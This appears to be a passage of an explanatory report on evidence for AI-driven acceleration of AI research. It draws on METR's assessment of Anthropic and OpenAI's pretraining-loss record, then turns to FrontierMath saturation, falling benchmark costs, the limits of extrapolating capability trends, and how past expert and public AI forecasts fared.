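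METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI assistance alone sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Ramez Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse at messy real work than benchmark trends imply.

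Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under Amdahl's law, that increase could be consistent with a company moving only about twice as fast. If writing code took half of all research time and became eight times faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1.8. The other half might be spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

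nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was just later to use the same kind of training on a large scale.

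This explanation fits the public data well, but METR, which had seen private data, still credited AI with most of the speed-up by October 2026. It also thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's account could still explain how the acceleration began. A new training method should produce one lasting increase in speed, whereas AI assistance should produce further increases as the models improve.

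### What OpenAI's loss record measures

OpenAI's evidence concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before any training to reason or follow instructions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The *loss* on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of zero. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% and then 12.5%, the losses are 0.69 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, the same as if the model had given the correct token 25% both times.

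In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the average loss of the company's models on part of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

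Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and would take about one year at the new rate.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean sevenfold faster progress in AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on later training, which produced OpenAI's biggest gains in 2024 and 2025. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic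 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

The old rate was therefore low partly because OpenAI was improving its models in ways that the loss doesn't measure. Pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* in the newsletter thezvi. The loss had also fallen faster before, without any contribution from AI agents, when it dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other.

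The measure has faults too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect the comparison if the company did not correct for it. The test set is also small. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code, so a drop of 0.01 may represent a larger improvement at 0.75 than at 0.95.

### Why did the loss fall faster?

Steady growth in computing power should not produce an acceleration. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing removes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. If that gap were 0.4 and each increase removed 15% of what remained, the first three increases would lower the loss by 0.06, 0.051 and 0.043. A sudden acceleration requires a jump in computing, more efficient methods or better data.

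OpenAI may have had a backlog of untapped gains from pretraining, research and computing power. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit.

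Better data alone can have a large effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The largest models use more than ten million times as much computing as those in the experiment, so the relative effects of data and recipes may differ at that scale.

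OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He has little reason to play down his company's AI, so the record is weak evidence that AI had already transformed AI research by late 2026.

Pachocki thinks that could change as soon as 2027. Pretraining researchers have a history of missing simple ideas for years, and he expects that models might find many of them quickly, as they did in mathematics. If the recent fall in loss came mainly from a backlog, the loss should start to level off once OpenAI has used it up. If the loss kept falling this fast for several more years without a matching surge in computing or data, that would be much better evidence that AI was doing the work.

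## Capability trends, past predictions and expert surveys

AI has improved quickly, but fast progress does not show how far away a ceiling is, because early growth can look much the same whether it will stop soon or much later. Past predictions are also a mixed guide, since sceptics badly underestimated AI in mathematics and enthusiasts often expected its practical effects years too early.

### FrontierMath and the ceiling of a test

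FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to be extremely hard for AI. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a computer can mark it. Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems at launch in November 2024. It added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a specialist would need several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest.

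When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. On a corrected version of the test, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

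Corrections to FrontierMath account for some of the rise in scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and that scores rose across the board after Epoch addressed them. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. Even then, excluding those problems would raise the launch score only from 5% to about 8%, so most of the improvement is real.

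OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version, along with their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro, since five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. OpenAI's access also can't explain Anthropic's 88%, because it gave Anthropic no advantage.

A score of 97.6% means Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. A far better model could solve only one more, so the result shows the test's ceiling rather than the model's. Astra scored only 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, which left plenty of room for improvement, but that room is shrinking too. By October 29, according to Epoch AI, AI systems and people had solved 17 of its 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

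### The falling price of a given score

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate uses five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each score, it tracks the cheapest model that could reach that score at each date, counting all the tokens the model used.

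The best-known example is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents a question. This example is unusually favorable, because the price fell more than 700-fold, whereas a 13-fold annual fall would have cut it about 47-fold in 18 months.

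Prices also fall more slowly as a capability gets older. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the average drop is 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score and 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates are equivalent to drops of about 75-fold and five-fold a year. Developers may also have trained some models specifically for these tests, which would make useful work look cheaper than it is.

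A lower price lets far more people get the best available result, though it does not improve that result. Suppose a proof like the one for Navier–Stokes costs $3 million in computing. If that price fell 13-fold a year, the proof would cost about $18,000 after two years, which many university departments could afford. Nobody knows whether the price of such long projects falls as fast as the price of answering exam questions.

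### Why early growth cannot locate a ceiling

Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly at first, slows about halfway up and then levels off. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and would both double every year if nothing slowed them. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The standard formula for the size after t years is

K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^t),

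where K is the ceiling.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After three years the curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. Tests of AI are rarely precise enough to detect a difference that small. On a test with 41 problems, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

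A forecaster also sees only one curve and has to estimate both its growth rate and its ceiling from the same data. A value of 7.5 after three years could equally mean a ceiling of 100 with growth by a factor of 2 a year, or a ceiling of 1,000 with growth by a factor of 1.96. This ambiguity affects optimists as much as sceptics.

Another problem is that test scores cannot go above 100%, so a score nearing that limit has to level off even if the underlying capability is still accelerating. The best Tier 4 score rose by 57 points between January and June 2026, which left only 12 points to gain. The smaller rise of fewer than ten points between June and September therefore does not necessarily mean that progress slowed.

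Estimates of what is within reach of AI models can quickly go out of date. In October 2025 the best result on a single run of FrontierMath was 29%, but 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. From this, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) inferred the limit in its title. Eight months later Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the test's three easier tiers, so the limit didn't hold for later models. It may have been right for the models of 2025, though the faulty problems probably made their limit look lower than it was.

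New methods can also start new trends. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four sources of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), longer thinking before an answer, and better software around the model. If one levelled off, another could keep the overall trend going. To show that a ceiling is close, a sceptic therefore needs a reason from outside the trend, such as a law of physics or an experiment that nobody can speed up. Naam's argument from computational complexity at least offered such a reason.

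### Predictions that AI was decades away

The past predictions discussed here concern research or skilled work, have a date, and had a reasonably clear outcome by early December 2026, so they can be scored. Some come from surveys and markets, and the rest are well-known remarks by individuals. The remarks are a biased sample because people repeat bold claims, especially ones that turned out wrong. The remarks therefore show what kinds of mistake people made, but not how common each kind was.

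AI researchers greatly underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a large survey in autumn 2023, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI did both within about three years. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, cited by Todd, put the expected date for a Millennium-type problem at about 2054, up from about 2050. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after that survey.

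In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question, whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answer of 277 experts was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

One event cannot show that a 10% forecast was wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. The experts' written reasons are more informative. Some noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Past rates are normally a sensible basis for a forecast, but this one reflected progress without AI. Others thought AI would need "entirely new architectures". One specialist wrote that the AI of the time "does not seem to be able to do this sort of creative mathematical work". That may have been fair in 2025, but the unit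 distance construction contradicted it within a year.

A few forecasters gave low numbers for a different reason. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and these forecasters thought this ruled out the early dates no matter what AI could do. The 10% figure therefore understates what some of them expected from AI.

Individual forecasts from the same year conflicted. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium Prize problems. In July Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast the kind of progress that followed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Demis Hassabis, whom LEAP's more optimistic members often cited, had said in January that his company was 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems.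 It turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a competitor solved it about two months later than he had predicted.

People who bet on such questions did little better. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave only a 4% chance that any model would score 90% or more by the end of the year. They may have been partly right about the test as it then stood, since its faulty problems could have made 90% impossible.

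Not all forecasters underestimated progress. Participants in one survey predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd missed by much more, with a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026. He blames this partly on treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small. If capability is growing exponentially, that rise is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

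### Promises that came late

In the most famous optimistic forecast, from 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, nearly 30 years after the deadline. A good candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, a question about logic from the 1930s that a program settled in 1996, also nearly 30 years late.

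More recent promises have often failed when they concerned jobs rather than test scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and by September it had settled five of 11. The only success was an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.
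- Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Companies used coding agents in 2025, so Altman could reasonably claim at least a partial success. Amodei's date was wrong, but by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. Todd's rule is that if the head of an AI company promises something within six months, it will probably take six to 18 months. That rule comes from software and mathematics, and it may be too optimistic for laboratories and hospitals.

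In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. The company missed that date, and a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. Even if the trials had started on time, testing would have taken several years.

In recent years, sceptics have been most wrong about what models can work out, while enthusiasts have been most wrong about how soon those abilities would change work in hospitals and offices. This is not a general rule, because Simon and Newell were enthusiasts whose predictions about what computers could do in mathematics were decades too early.

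### What people expect now

Anthropic published a survey in October 2026 that asked directly about scientific discovery. Among the 1,334 staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults in August and weighted the results to represent the country. In September, it surveyed another 7,613 adults, and 44% expected AI to reach this level by 2030. The increase is too large to be sampling error alone. It came in the month of the Navier–Stokes result, but the survey can't establish whether that result caused it.

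Anthropic staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group think current AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expect it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. For each of the eight tasks in the survey, between 19% and 40% of the public said AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of Anthropic staff said the same.

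In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament for predicting world events, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues,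 2025).

These dates are less certain than they sound. Still assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The same panel was too cautious about the near future. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already do so on tasks that take a person 3.1 hours.

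### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from differences between the questions. One brilliant result would show that AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery, whereas AGI by the panel's definition requires AI to master every occupation. If AI surpassed professionals in 99 occupations by 2032 and in the hundredth in 2050, the date for AGI would be 2050, even if AI had been making major discoveries for 20 years. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would not have qualified either, because OpenAI had not released it. A late date for AGI therefore does not imply that AI will contribute little to science before then.

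Timing also matters, because the panel answered before the unit distance result of May 20 and Anthropic's staff answered after it, in August. Some of the staff may also have seen even stronger unreleased models.

The two groups of respondents also differ. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools, while more of the public work in manual or service jobs. People who expect powerful AI are also more likely to join an AI company, and such a company's value depends partly on that expectation. These biases make the staff's 91% weak evidence about 2030. The public's 39% isn't a neutral estimate either, since many of them have hardly used AI. Among Americans who use it regularly at work, 56% thought it would master at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it.

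Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would develop new cures for cancer on its own. The institute revised its summary after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario could still think it had no chance of being the most popular answer.

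*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Navier–Stokes proof came three months after that forecast, but it might not count even after publication because OpenAI's staff steered the agents.

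Forecasts about medicine depend on approval and sales as well as discovery. LEAP's experts predicted in 2025 that drugs discovered with AI would account for 5% of US sales of recently approved drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters predicted 45% for 2040, although Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts had. An expert could predict both a 5% share and a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 without contradiction, because a treatment discovered in 2029 would usually still be in trials in 2030.
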